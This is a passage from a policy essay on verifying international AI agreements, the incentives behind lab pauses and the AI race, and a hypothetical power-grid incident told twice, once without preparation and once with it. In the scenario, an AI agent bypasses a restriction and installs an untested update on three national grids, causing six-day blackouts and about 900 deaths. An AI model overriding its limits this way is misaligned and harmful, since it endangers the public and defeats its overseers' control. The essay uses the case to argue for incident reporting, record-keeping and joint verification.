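Leaders would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Seismologists could not have told Kennedy and Khrushchev whether to agree on three inspections a year or seven. Better instruments could likewise reduce disagreement about AI but not settle it. A treaty would also need penalties that governments were prepared to use.

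A meaningful pause in AI development would need the agreement of several leading laboratories in several countries, according to a passage from Anthropic in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A company that paused alone might lose its place to a competitor.

Whether leaders agree to monitoring depends largely on what they think winning the AI race would bring. If they expect rivals to keep catching up, they may each accept some monitoring in return for warning of the other's progress. A government that believes a small lead could give it lasting dominance has little reason to reveal how advanced it is. Daley accepts that no verification system can create an interest in restraint. A disaster might persuade a leader to want restraint, but so might an election, the cost of the race or evidence that the lead is temporary.

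### One blackout, with and without preparation

Suppose an American company's AI agent maintains software for power grids in eastern China, Texas and Germany. The agent bypasses a restriction and installs an untested update on all three grids. The resulting blackouts last six days, and about 900 people die.

In the first version, nobody has prepared. Chinese engineers find that foreign software has shut down their grid, and their government suspects an attack. Chinese officials use the AI incident channel, but the American official who answers knows nothing about the AI agent responsible. The AI company finds the cause on the third day, but its lawyers delay the announcement until the fifth. By then, a routine clean-up has deleted some of the agent's records. China accuses the United States of sabotage, and the United States refuses to share the model because China might copy it. Both countries'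 armed forces begin secret work on using AI against power grids. At the United Nations, diplomats spend a year arguing over what counts as an AI incident, then adopt a declaration calling for responsible behaviour.

In the second version, the agent makes the same mistake, but the law requires the company to preserve its records and tell the American government within 12 hours. An official who has practised with Chinese counterparts sends Beijing a notice identifying the agent and the faulty update. Engineers remove the update, and the power returns on the third day. Specialists from both countries then meet at a jointly verified data centre in Singapore. They rerun the agent from the saved records, without seeing the model's weights, and watch it install the update again. Chinese officials still blame American carelessness, but they stop calling the blackout an attack.

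Two draft agreements are ready. The first requires independent tests before an AI agent can control a power grid, and lets foreign inspectors examine the results. The leaders sign it five months after the blackout. The second would monitor large training runs with devices that engineers have already tried in both countries. The leaders shelve it because the American president still thinks the United States can win the AI race.
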